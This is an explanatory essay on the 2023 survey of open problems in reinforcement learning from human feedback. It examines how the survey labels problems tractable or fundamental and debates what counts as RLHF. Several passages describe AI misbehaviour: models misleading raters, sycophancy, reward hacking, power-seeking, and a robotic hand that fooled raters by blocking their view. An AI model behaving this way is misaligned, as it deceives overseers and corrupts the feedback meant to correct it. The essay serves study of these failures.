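# When is a limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback fundamental rather than tractable?

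## What is RLHF, and who divided its problems into tractable and fundamental?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. A programmer can write a rule that computes this reward for a game with a score. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for helpful answers to questions, but most people can look at two answers and pick the more helpful one. So RLHF has people compare or rate outputs, trains a second model to predict their judgements, and uses its predictions as the reward.

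Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea of RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn an actor's goals from their behaviour. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the version that became standard. By 2023 RLHF was the main method developers used to adjust large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) before releasing them. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat were all adjusted this way.

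### The three steps

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as a combination of feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. The policy is the model being trained. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the reply a user reads is sampled from that distribution. Training normally starts from a base model that has already learned from web text. The survey writes this base model as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

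Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether mixing bleach and vinegar makes a better bathroom cleaner. The developer samples two answers from the base model. Answer A warns that mixing them gives off chlorine gas, and answer B recommends the mixture.

**Collecting feedback.** A human rater reads both answers and prefers A. The survey's equation for this step is

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

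Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th example, a pair of answers, and $\sim$ means it is drawn from the base model. $\mathcal{H}$ is the human, whose desires supposedly agree with some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$. The term $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, such as a lapse of attention, and $y_i$ is the resulting feedback, such as "A over B". Raters can also give scores, labels, corrections or written comments, but choosing between two answers is the usual example for chatbots and takes less thought than giving a score.

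**Fitting the reward model.** The developer gathers many such comparisons into a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and fits a reward model $\hat{r}_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, so that its outputs match the human choices as closely as possible. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = \ell(\hat{r}_\phi(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(\hat{r}_\phi(x_n), y_n) + \lambda_r(\phi)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the reward model predicted each piece of feedback. The term $\lambda_r$ is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the model from fitting quirks of the particular dataset. Cross-entropy is a common loss for pairs of answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2. A standard formula turns the gap of 1.0 into a predicted probability that the rater prefers A: $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the rater does prefer A, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73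 \approx 0.31$. If the rater prefers B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order.

The reward model gives each output a single number, called a scalar reward. It can also score answers that no person has read, which makes the method practical because the last step needs far more scores than raters could supply.

**Optimising the policy.** The developer now adjusts the base model so that its answers score well. The new parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ maximise

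$$R(\theta_{\text{new}}) = \sum_x \pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(x)\,\bigl[\hat{r}_\phi(x) + \lambda_p(x)\bigr]$$

The sum is an average over every possible answer $x$, weighted by the probability that the new policy gives it. Each answer contributes its reward plus a second regulariser, $\lambda_p$, which typically penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. A common form is $\lambda_p = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this term is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's.

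If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the probability of answer A from 0.02 to 0.08, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$. This leaves about 1.06 of A's reward of 1.2, so the change is still worthwhile. A junk reply that repeats the word "warning" fifty times might get a reward of 3.0, well above A's, if warnings and human approval went together in the training comparisons. But the base model would almost never produce it. If its initial probability is $e^{-40}$, raising that to 0.08 would incur a penalty of about 3.7, which is more than the reward, so the optimiser would not do it. Without the penalty, the junk reply would score higher than both real answers. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty often learned to output nonsense.

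Developers then repeat the cycle, sampling answers from the updated policy and asking raters for new comparisons. With language models they usually run the steps one after another, though in principle all three can run at once.

Casper and colleagues present these equations as a simplification and list where the first one fails. Many people give feedback, not one. Their values may not fit any reward function. Their judgements change with context, and they sometimes help to produce the examples, as when a rater holds a conversation with the model and so steers what it writes. In an appendix they propose a fuller version, which in slightly simplified notation is

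$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}_j, c_i, v(x_i, \pi_\theta))$$

The human $\mathcal{H}_j$ is now one draw from a population, $c_i$ is the context in which that person judges, and $v$ is a rendering function that determines what the person sees. For example, a rater might see only a flat picture of a robot in a three-dimensional scene, or might have tools for inspecting the model's internals as well as its output. Standard practice leaves out most of this, and several of the problems on the survey's list result from these omissions.

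### The survey and its definition

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, and 31 co-authors from universities and research groups in the United States and Europe released the survey in July 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. They reviewed more than 250 papers. By then, deployed models trained with RLHF had leaked private information, made up facts, flattered users and broken their own rules in response to jailbreak prompts. Product teams knew about many of these failures, but little public work had systematically described the method's problems.

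Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the survey's co-authors, had earlier written a long post on the problems of RLHF. In the comments on *open problems and fundamental limitations of rlhf*, which announced the survey on the forum LessWrong, a reply on the authors' behalf singled out his post as something they had paid attention to when designing the paper.

Casper and colleagues group RLHF's problems by the step at which they arise and label each one tractable or fundamental. A tractable problem is one that better methodology could reasonably address within the RLHF framework. A fundamental problem is one so substantial that overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". In a footnote they call the distinction soft. They count raters' simple mistakes as tractable, for example, because developers can clearly address them, even though nobody can eliminate them entirely.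 They also expect improvements to RLHF to alleviate many of the fundamental problems.

The next clause of the arXiv text contains a slip that could mislead readers about the survey's main claim. After granting that better practice can alleviate many fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues write that these "could be fully addressed with RLHF", where they must mean "could not". The same wording appears in the main text and Appendix B. In both places they conclude that developers must avoid or compensate for such problems, which would not follow if RLHF could fully address them. They write in their closing discussion that RLHF cannot fully solve these problems, and Casper (2023) writes that some problems "cannot fully be solved" in a plain-language summary published under the same title that September for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

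Developers should respond to a fundamental problem by not using RLHF or by compensating with other safety measures. Casper and colleagues focus mostly on compensating. They recommend "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection that fail in different ways, and the layers they discuss include adversarial testing, outside audits and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. In his summary, Casper also recalls that in 2023 Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described RLHF as a "basic solution" meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. By that description, few of RLHF's inventors would have been surprised by a list of its limitations. Casper worried that companies had come to rely on it as the default.

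The label matters because it determines where developers should put their effort. If careless rating is tractable, a developer should improve working conditions and check the ratings. If raters' inability to judge very hard tasks is fundamental, no amount of such care is enough, and the developer has to add something else. A developer who mistakes a fundamental problem for a tractable one wastes work on it, and one who makes the opposite mistake gives up on a method that only needed repair.

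### The tally

In Appendix B, Casper and colleagues label each of 23 problems as tractable or fundamental, usually with a sentence or two of reasons. They consider 13 tractable and 10 fundamental.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (10) | 6: finding representative raters and getting good feedback from them; raters' harmful opinions; raters who poison the data; simple mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; bias in collecting examples | 4: tasks too hard for people to judge; raters whom a model can mislead; cost against quality of data; richness against efficiency of feedback |
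| Reward model (5) | 1: difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models | 4: fitting one person's values into a reward function; fitting a diverse society into one; misgeneralisation from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy (6) | 4: difficulty of optimising policies; vulnerability to adversaries; biases from the pretrained model; mode collapse (loss of variety in outputs) | 2: failure in deployment despite correct rewards in training; power-seeking |
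| Joint training of reward model and policy (2) | 2: shifts in the data that training itself causes; efficiency against overfitting | 0 |

The fundamental labels are concentrated on the reward model, where they apply to four of the five problems. Reward hacking, in the table's second row, means getting a higher reward while serving the intended goal no better, or worse. Misgeneralisation means that a reward model learns the wrong lesson from accurate ratings, for instance that longer answers are better because the better answers in its data happened to be long.

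Misgeneralisation of the reward model is also the only entry on which the survey is inconsistent. In Appendix B, Casper and colleagues label it fundamental, but in the body of the arXiv text they label the same problem, under the same heading, tractable. By the body's labels, 14 problems are tractable and 9 are fundamental. Their comment in the appendix would support either label, since they write that better sampling can and should address the problem in practice, but also that no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of cases. They call this problem marginal, along with four others: raters' simple mistakes, the difficulty of fitting one person's values into a reward function, vulnerability to adversaries, and failure in deployment despite correct rewards.

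## What reasons did the survey give, and do they form one criterion?

In effect, the survey calls a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. In Appendix B, Casper and colleagues give a reason for each of their 23 labels, usually in a sentence or two, so a reader can check whether they applied this definition consistently. Eleven of the 13 reasons for the tractable label include some form of the words "can be addressed", followed by a remedy such as better selection of raters, improved base models or advances in reinforcement learning. The ten reasons for the fundamental label vary much more, and only one plainly applies the definition.

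### The reasons behind the fundamental labels

The definition fits best where tasks are too hard for people to judge. Casper and colleagues argue that, because human cognitive capacity is limited, people cannot be expected to evaluate a superhuman model properly on complex tasks, and that solving this would mean "no longer using human feedback in the way that RLHF does". Suppose a model writes two long proofs that no mathematician can follow. RLHF needs a rater to pick the better one, and higher pay or clearer instructions will not make the rater able to do so. The developer has to get the judgement from somewhere else, which changes the method. The premise can be disputed, but the argument has the form that the definition requires.

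The survey uses a different test for the problem that models can mislead human raters. It calls this problem fundamental because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome", especially when the policy is under pressure to win approval. It gives a similar reason for reward hacking, which will always be possible if the reward model is imperfect. In both cases, the reason is that the problem cannot be removed completely. That condition is much easier to meet than the one in the definition, because a problem can persist forever at a level nobody minds, without giving anyone a reason to abandon RLHF.

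Casper and colleagues call two trade-offs fundamental because they are "unavoidable in practice". One is between the cost of feedback and its quality, since a long chatbot conversation takes more effort to judge than a short one. The other is between how rich the feedback is and how efficiently it can be collected, since a written critique conveys more than a click but takes longer. Both trade-offs apply to any method that relies on people's work. A developer who replaced RLHF with training on human demonstrations of a task would still face them. Casper and colleagues note that demonstrations are often harder to gather than feedback because they take more effort and expertise.

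For misgeneralisation by the reward model or the policy, the survey gives the mathematical reason described earlier, that no finite sample can cover every case. Casper and colleagues add that real-world use will always differ from training. Both reasons also apply to a spam filter and to any learned system a developer might adopt in place of RLHF.

The oddest entry concerns a single reward function for a diverse society. It is labeled fundamental, but the comment under it begins with "Trivial", and Casper and colleagues call the problem a broader limitation of AI alignment "instead of being a fundamental limitation with RLHF". Read literally, the comment contradicts the label. The reason given for power-seeking is "Power is instrumentally useful for agents", meaning that resources and influence help with almost any goal. That is a claim about agents in general, not about human feedback or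 reward models.

The remaining entry, on fitting one person's values into a reward function, mixes two kinds of reason. Casper and colleagues expect better modelling to help but doubt that it can capture the context of human judgements perfectly. They also cite doubts about the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising a reward can capture any goal. The second reason comes fairly close to meeting the definition, since a developer who gave up the reward function would no longer be doing RLHF.

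These differences affect the survey's advice to avoid fundamental problems or compensate for them. Avoiding RLHF makes sense if people cannot judge a task, but doing so does not solve the problem if people disagree about values or data are finite. Compensating also becomes harder. Casper and colleagues warn that many of the problems are not unique to RLHF, so a developer may struggle to find other safety measures that fail in different ways.

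### Similar problems with different labels

Simple mistakes and being misled both come from human fallibility. Casper and colleagues call mistakes tractable and being misled fundamental, but they give almost the same reason for each label. They write that mistakes "can never fully be overcome" and, of being misled, that fallibility "cannot fully be overcome."

The phrase about pressure from the policy may justify the difference, because a majority vote tends to cancel careless errors but not errors that the policy has learned to produce. Suppose each of five raters independently picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time. Their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the policy finds a style of wrong answer that fools 60% of raters, the majority vote is wrong about 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single rater.

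However, the survey's account of mistakes makes this distinction less clear. Casper and colleagues report that mistakes can be correlated across raters, who may share misconceptions or may all favour evasive answers when asked to pick text that meets certain constraints. Voting does not remove shared errors, whatever their cause.

A similar difficulty arises with partial observability, where raters see only part of the situation. Casper and colleagues call it tractable because developers can show raters all the information the policy has, though they admit that presenting it clearly may be hard. Their example is an experiment reported by Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the raters could not tell the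 difference. The policy won approval by exploiting a weakness in human evaluation. This can also fairly be called misleading the raters, which Casper and colleagues consider a fundamental problem.

The survey's reasons conflict more plainly over cost, because it treats extra spending as the problem in one entry and the solution in another. It classifies the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental because good examples take more effort to obtain. But it classifies the difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models as tractable because developers can address it "by performing thorough and expensive evaluations".

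The strangest pairing concerns two ways a trained policy can fail, since a reader who saw only the survey's reasons might well swap their labels. Casper and colleagues note that an attacker can make a policy fail even if its training reward was perfect and it handles a wide range of ordinary situations well. They label this vulnerability tractable because developers can use robust optimisation, which trains a model to withstand the worst inputs anyone can find for it. But in the same entry they concede that certified robustness, a guarantee that no attack of a given type will succeed, has "empirically been intractable" against practical threats. They label a policy's failure in deployment fundamental, yet write that better sampling "can and should" address it.

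The two problems also overlap. In their later discussion of complementary safety measures, Casper and colleagues give adversarial prompts as an example of the shift between training and deployment. That shift is part of their reason for calling deployment failure fundamental. The survey therefore classifies an example of a fundamental problem as tractable, and it is probably the hardest example, since attackers look for inputs that training missed.

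They mark both of these problems as marginal, along with three others:

| Marginal problem | Label | What developers can do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' simple mistakes | Tractable | Improve working conditions and check quality | Some human error |
| Policies' vulnerability to adversaries | Tractable | Use robust optimisation | No certified robustness against practical attacks so far |
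| Fitting one person's values into a reward function | Fundamental | Model people better | Context that nobody can model perfectly; doubts about the reward hypothesis |
| Reward model misgeneralising from correct labels | Fundamental | Sample better | Cases outside any finite sample; differences between training and deployment |
| Policy failing in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental | Sample better | The same as for the reward model |

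In every row, developers can reduce the problem within RLHF, but some of it remains. The reasons therefore do not explain why two rows have one label and three have the other. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "addressed", which seems to mean "reduced" in the tractable entries. In the fundamental entries, Casper and colleagues grant that developers can reduce the problem, then ask whether they could ever eliminate it. Applying either test to every entry would change some labels: many fundamental problems would become tractable under the first, and raters' simple mistakes would become fundamental under the second.

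### Sycophancy under three headings

A developer who has seen a particular failure and wants to know which label applies to it faces another problem. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by praising a weak essay because the user seems proud of it. Casper and colleagues discuss it in three places:

- Under raters' harmful biases and opinions, which they label tractable, it is pandering to those biases.
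- Under raters whom a model can mislead, which they label fundamental, it is one of the misleading behaviours to which RLHF can contribute.
- Under power-seeking, also fundamental, it is an example of a model influencing the people it talks to.

These entries need not contradict one another, because the survey sorts causes and one behaviour can have several. If a model flatters because its raters happened to hold strong political views, a developer can recruit different raters, but that will not help much if the cause is that nearly everyone rates agreement highly. The developer would first have to find out which cause is responsible, and the survey offers little help with that. Casper and colleagues write that the extent to which RLHF causes sycophancy "remains unclear", and that sycophancy also appears in pretrained models that have had no RLHF.

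Confident but wrong answers present the same difficulty. The survey lists them under the fundamental problem that humans can be misled, because confidence can win approval from raters who don't know the right answer. It also lists them under the tractable problem of biases from the pretrained model. If confidence and correctness go together in the base model's text, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and the policy becomes more confident whether or not it is right. Casper and colleagues propose better base models as the remedy for this second problem, but those would not help raters who are swayed by a confident tone.

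### The defence that the line is soft

Casper and colleagues anticipated some of these complaints. They call the distinction soft, and their main text contrasts "relatively tractable" problems with "more fundamental" ones. Casper kept this comparative wording in his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. On this view, the labels are a rough guide to where effort within RLHF will be productive, and a few disputable cases don't make them less useful.

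That is a good answer for some of the pairs. A line can be useful without being sharp, and people still talk about cold and warm days although no exact temperature separates them. But this defence holds only if the problems lie along one scale, with the marginal ones near the middle. Neither the trade-off between cost and quality nor the difficulty of serving a diverse society with one reward function lies near the middle. Both problems would survive a change of method, so the definition does not fit them, yet Casper and colleagues do not mark either as marginal.

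A looser reading of the definition helps a little more. The survey calls fundamental problems "substantial enough" to require another method, so the criterion may be how much trouble would remain after developers had done RLHF as well as they could. Careless mistakes would leave little, and superhuman tasks would leave a great deal. This is probably the most charitable interpretation, but it does not explain why the survey labels vulnerability to adversaries tractable while listing jailbreaks among the failures that RLHF has not prevented in deployed systems. Appendix B also does not estimate the remaining trouble for any of the 23 problems, so another researcher could not apply the looser reading and expect to get the same labels.

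The first arXiv version of the survey, from July 2023, labels reward-model misgeneralisation tractable, which conflicts with the label in Appendix B of the September 2023 version. The other 22 labels are the same in both versions.

The change removed an inconsistency. Originally the reward model's misgeneralisation was labelled tractable and the policy's fundamental, although in both cases a model generalises wrongly from limited examples. Appendix B labels both fundamental and gives the same reason for each, word for word. Perhaps writing the reasons down exposed the mismatch, though the authors do not explain the change. They could equally have labelled both problems tractable, since the shared reason begins with the remedy. The argument from finite samples also applies to at least one problem they left as tractable, bias in collecting examples, because even the better-curated dataset they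 propose as a remedy would be finite.

### How later papers restate the distinction

Later authors have tended to drop the qualifications. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), an ethical and technical critique of RLHF, describes tractable challenges as ones deemed solvable within the RLHF framework and fundamental challenges as ones that require an alternative to it. This is close to the survey's definition, but it leaves out the option of compensating for a fundamental problem, which Casper and colleagues stressed. A reader of the shorter version could conclude that each of the ten fundamental problems is a reason to abandon RLHF.

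At least one later paper describes the survey's labels differently from the survey itself. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, a study of whether safety filters can remove all harmful output from a language model, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) write that the survey separates "tractable reward-modeling issues" from irreducible limits on what human evaluators can assess. This appears to class reward-model problems as tractable and problems with human judgement as fundamental. In the survey's Appendix B, however, four of the five reward-model problems are fundamental, and six of the ten problems with human feedback are tractable. A generous reading is that Dutt and colleagues mean only the tractable reward-modelling issues, but the survey lists just one, the cost of evaluating reward models. "Irreducible" is also too strong, because Casper and colleagues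 expect better practice to reduce many of the fundamental problems.

Their version is nevertheless simpler than the original. It attributes the limit to people and treats the technical problems as fixable, which may be why a reader would remember the survey that way. It also fits the Appendix B entry that follows the definition most closely, which is about tasks too hard for people to judge.

Other papers cite the survey for RLHF's faults in general. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites it in its introduction, where it attributes several "well-documented limitations" to the standard method. One is over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots. Casper and colleagues call this reward hacking and label it fundamental. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, works on the reward signal within RLHF. The two positions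 are compatible if the aim is to reduce the exploitation rather than eliminate it, but someone who read only the newer paper would have no reason to think the problem differs in kind from any other engineering fault.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) refers readers to Casper and colleagues for an analysis of the "practical constraints of current approaches", a phrase that fits the tractable problems better than the fundamental ones. It also says that, without assistance during feedback, RLHF works only for tasks that people can reliably judge. This suggests that a rater who had an AI system's help in checking a long proof could still be taking part in RLHF. For Casper and colleagues, overcoming the limit on human judgement means no longer using human feedback as RLHF does. So even the entry that follows their definition most closely depends on how much help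 a rater can have before the method stops being RLHF.

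## Does the answer depend on what counts as RLHF?

Suppose an AI assistant lets a developer's raters judge long proofs that they couldn't judge before. One observer calls this an improvement to RLHF and concludes that the difficulty of judging hard tasks was tractable, while another calls it a replacement for RLHF and concludes that the difficulty was fundamental. They agree about the raters, the assistant and the results, and disagree only about what counts as RLHF, so no further experiment would settle the matter.

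One objection to the distinction between fundamental and tractable limitations is that it is arbitrary. If a fundamental problem is one that no form of RLHF can overcome, the label depends on which methods count as RLHF, and anyone can get the label they want by changing the definition. If RLHF means only the exact procedure developers used last year, every problem with it is fundamental because any fix changes the procedure, whereas if RLHF means any training on a reward, almost nothing is fundamental except the limits of machine learning itself.

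There is a bound on how much damage this can do. Let $M$ be the set of methods that count as RLHF, and call a problem fundamental if no method in $M$ overcomes it. Adding methods to $M$ can turn a fundamental problem into a tractable one, but never the reverse, because every method that worked before is still in the set. So a problem that is fundamental on the broadest reading of RLHF is fundamental on all of them, and a problem that is tractable on the narrowest reading is tractable on all of them. People who disagree about the boundary can disagree only about problems that the disputed methods, and no others, would overcome. (This assumes that "overcome" keeps one meaning throughout, which it does not in the survey's Appendix B.)

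### Narrow and broad readings

The argument about what RLHF covers predates the survey. In December 2022, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complained that people arguing about RLHF were mixing up several questions, and he took them one at a time in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022).

He first asked whether developers could safely build a very powerful general AI using RLHF with feedback from unaided humans. He called this plan the baseline, what developers would do if they "didn't really try much at all". Sometimes the raters would not know whether an action was good, so their feedback could not select for good actions. Sometimes they would be confidently wrong, and their feedback would train the model to deceive them. Even perfect feedback would not stop a model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power.

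Buck then asked whether RLHF "broadly construed" could be part of a workable plan. He meant pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it on an overseer's evaluations of its actions, whether or not the overseer is an unaided person. He thought it could, and that the best strategies then available involved human overseers with help from AI and other software. But he was reluctant to call broad RLHF a plan, because backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust a network's parameters, will probably also be part of any good plan, and nobody calls that an alignment technique.

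The survey lists as fundamental two problems that Buck also raised about unaided raters, that some tasks are too hard for people to judge and that a model can mislead them. Buck treated these as objections to the version with unaided raters, and he was optimistic about research that gave raters help and kept the rest of the method. So he could have agreed that both problems were real without agreeing that they were fundamental.

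The researcher davidad commented on Buck's post that most of it answered easy questions. One was whether RLHF "narrowly construed" is plausibly sufficient for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and the answer was "of course not". Another was whether RLHF "very broadly construed" is plausibly useful, and the answer was "of course yes". He thought the important question was whether to do research on particular schemes that use RLHF as a building block. Buck had endorsed such research with little argument, and davidad worried that careful reasoning about the easy questions would make readers trust Buck's answer to the hard one. Buck replied that he hadn't intended this, and that people do conflate the questions.

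davidad's two easy questions differ in two ways at once. One concerns a narrow method and whether it is sufficient, and the other concerns a broad method and whether it is useful. The survey's test is about sufficiency. A defender who replies that RLHF is a useful component has therefore not contradicted it, and Casper and colleagues themselves expect RLHF to keep playing a major role. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who shows that unaided raters are not enough has shown very little about a scheme in which the raters have help.

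The charge of arbitrariness comes from applying Buck and davidad's distinction to the survey's definition. Neither was criticising the survey, which appeared seven months after they wrote.

### How far the broad reading stretches

In the post, Buck had also defended fine-tuning on an overseer's feedback by saying that training a model on a reward signal "is basically all of machine learning". davidad objected that people were worried about human feedback, while Buck's answer was about any reward signal. A base model is also trained to minimise a number when it learns to predict the next word, but few people would call that RLHF. Buck conceded that he had conflated the two, though he doubted that it affected the situation much.

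Robert Kirk, another commenter, asked what the alternative to human feedback was. davidad suggested training a policy to achieve precisely specified goals inside a simulation of the world. People would watch the simulation and write better goals if they disliked what happened. The policy would never be rewarded for pleasing them, so training would not push it to make their judgements systematically wrong. He compared this to holding back some historical data when training a financial model, so that the model cannot fit the data later used to test it.

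Kirk was not convinced, because he doubted that anyone could formally specify most of what people care about. He also pointed out that people who keep rewriting goals until the results look good are still selecting for results that look good, so a weaker pressure to please them remains.

davidad's proposal is clearly not RLHF on the survey's definition, because nobody trains a reward model on human evaluations. If Kirk is right, it nevertheless keeps a milder form of the problem that raters can be misled. A developer can leave RLHF, then, without leaving the problem behind. What matters for this problem is how directly human approval shapes the policy, and that varies by degree.

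A commenter posting as JanB argued that one of the complaints in Buck's post, that raters may not know the answer or may be wrong, is specific to RLHF, and that schemes for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) try to address it. A model that waits for its chance to seize power, however, could arise from any reinforcement learning that rewards only outputs, including those schemes. Adding assisted oversight to $M$ might therefore change whether the rater problem counts as fundamental, but it would not change whether power-seeking does. This contrast holds even though "specific to RLHF" is a little strong, since training on demonstrations also suffers when the demonstrators are wrong.

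### Where the survey puts the boundary

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as requiring feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. They exclude the methods some developers use to train language models directly on written human feedback, because these methods have no reward model.

But the definition specifies the procedure and leaves open nearly everything about the human judgement that goes into it. It covers both a hurried worker clicking on one of two answers and a panel of experts who spend a week on each comparison with whatever software they like. In the discussion of Buck's post, davidad distinguished the judgement a rater gives by clicking from the judgement a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. RLHF as the survey defines it can use either, or anything in between.

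Casper and colleagues call hard tasks a fundamental limitation because a solution would no longer use human feedback as RLHF does. They seem to be assuming a narrower definition of RLHF than the one they give. If a person still makes the final comparison with an AI assistant's help, all three processes in their definition are in place. The limitation would then be fundamental only if people could not judge hard tasks well enough even with that help, which is a claim about what people can do, or if the help changed how the method uses human feedback, which would add a condition to the definition.

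Their section on remedies does not settle which they meant. It covers methods that "replace or combine with" parts of RLHF without distinguishing the replacements from the additions. Two of these methods are proposals for helping people judge. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable system. A later footnote gives both as examples of the harder work for which Christiano meant RLHF to prepare, which would make them successors to RLHF. If successors fall outside RLHF, Casper and colleagues were right to call the difficulty with hard tasks fundamental. But the two could just as well count as RLHF with better raters.

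RLHF can also be defined by the kind of training signal. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* ties RLHF to preferences, which developers use when there is no right answer, as in choosing the better of two poems. It contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where answers can be checked, for instance by running a test on a piece of code. On this view, a developer who replaces a baffled mathematician with a program that verifies proofs is no longer using RLHF. The survey's definition gives the same result because no person evaluates the output. But this replacement only works for tasks that a program can check. The quality of a long policy recommendation depends partly on values, so the developer still needs somebody's judgement.

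### Four methods and their labels

The table shows whether the method still counts as RLHF after each of four changes, under three readings of the term. The narrow reading allows only unaided raters, one reward model and one policy. The broad reading follows Buck and counts any fine-tuning on an overseer's evaluations. A note marks where requiring reinforcement learning would change the result.

| Method | Survey's three processes | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Label at stake |
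|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see critiques written by an AI | Yes | No | Yes | Tasks too hard to judge: fundamental on the narrow reading, tractable on the others if the critiques work |
| AI raters follow written principles | No, because the evaluations come from a model | No | Yes, if an AI can be the overseer | Cost against quality of feedback: tractable only on the broad reading, and only if the AI's ratings are good enough |
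| Each group of raters gets its own reward model | Yes | No | Yes | One reward function for a diverse society: fundamental on the narrow reading, tractable on the others if taken literally |
| The policy trains on preferences with no reward model | No | No | Yes, unless RLHF must include reinforcement learning | Reward hacking: tractable only on the broad reading, and only if removing the reward model prevents it |

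Every entry in the last column is conditional. The definition of RLHF determines whether a successful fix would count as RLHF, but it doesn't affect whether the fix works. If AI critiques turn out not to help raters, for example, it won't matter whether they count as RLHF.

For AI raters, the literal answer under the survey's definition is no, but Casper and colleagues give reasons to treat the case as close. They write that AI-generated feedback still depends on humans, because the models providing it learned from human data and because people write the prompts and decide how to use the results. They also think AI raters can make feedback much cheaper, but somebody must first make sure the rater has the right aims, which they call a bootstrapping problem. A developer who uses AI raters to escape the trade-off between cost and quality has therefore moved some of the expense to checking the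 rater.

Whether a limitation counts as fundamental can depend on how the problem is worded. The survey's entry concerns a *single* reward function, so training separate reward models for separate groups removes the problem as stated. But when two groups want opposite answers from the same chatbot, the developer still has to decide whose model to follow. Casper and colleagues say that none of the methods for handling several evaluators solves the problem of serving groups whose views conflict.

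Training without a reward model is the one case that the survey's authors explicitly rule out, and here the mathematics blurs the line. Buck points out that when developers train a policy with a KL penalty, the best possible result is the base model's distribution multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, as before. Solving for the reward gives

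$$r(x) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The last term is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore compute the difference between the rewards directly from the policy, without building a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that the survey cites, relies on this step.

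In the bleach and vinegar question, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the probability of the safe answer from 0.02 to 0.08 and lowered that of the dangerous one from 0.02 to 0.01. The rewards implied by these changes differ by $0.1 \times (\ln 4 - \ln 0.5) \approx 0.21$. With that gap, the usual formula gives a predicted probability of about 0.55 that the rater prefers the safe answer. If the rater did prefer it, training raises the prediction by adjusting the policy itself.

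So this method learns a scalar reward from human comparisons and stores it in the policy. It isn't RLHF if the definition requires a separate reward model, but it arguably is if learning a reward from people's preferences is enough. Reward hacking may change form, since there is no separate model to exploit. But the policy still learns from what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to the gap between human approval and human benefit.

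Removing the reward model removes the two problems that come from training a reward model and a policy together. Casper and colleagues describe these problems as rather unique to RLHF and label both tractable. This is awkward for a definition based on leaving the method, because the problems a developer is surest to escape by leaving are tractable, while limits the survey calls fundamental, such as finite data and conflicting values, would remain under the next method.

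### Is a soft boundary good enough?

The argument that a vague line can still be useful works better for the boundary of RLHF than it did for the labels "fundamental" and "tractable", because some problems keep the same label wherever the boundary is drawn. Careless rater mistakes are tractable under any definition, since RLHF with better-paid raters and checks on their work is still RLHF. The limited coverage of the training data is fundamental under any definition, since no finite dataset can cover every situation a deployed model will meet.

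The defence works, but the "fundamental" labels it supports are the least useful ones, because they apply to problems that most other methods share. Advice to avoid RLHF is more useful in disputed cases such as hard tasks, where something outside the narrow method might help.

The dispute may matter less to developers than it seems, because they would add AI assistance whether they considered hard tasks a fundamental problem for RLHF or a tractable one. They would differ on whether adding it compensates for RLHF's limits or improves RLHF. What counts as RLHF matters more to people who don't design the training, such as a regulator or a customer who learns only that a company "uses RLHF" and needs to know which version it uses.

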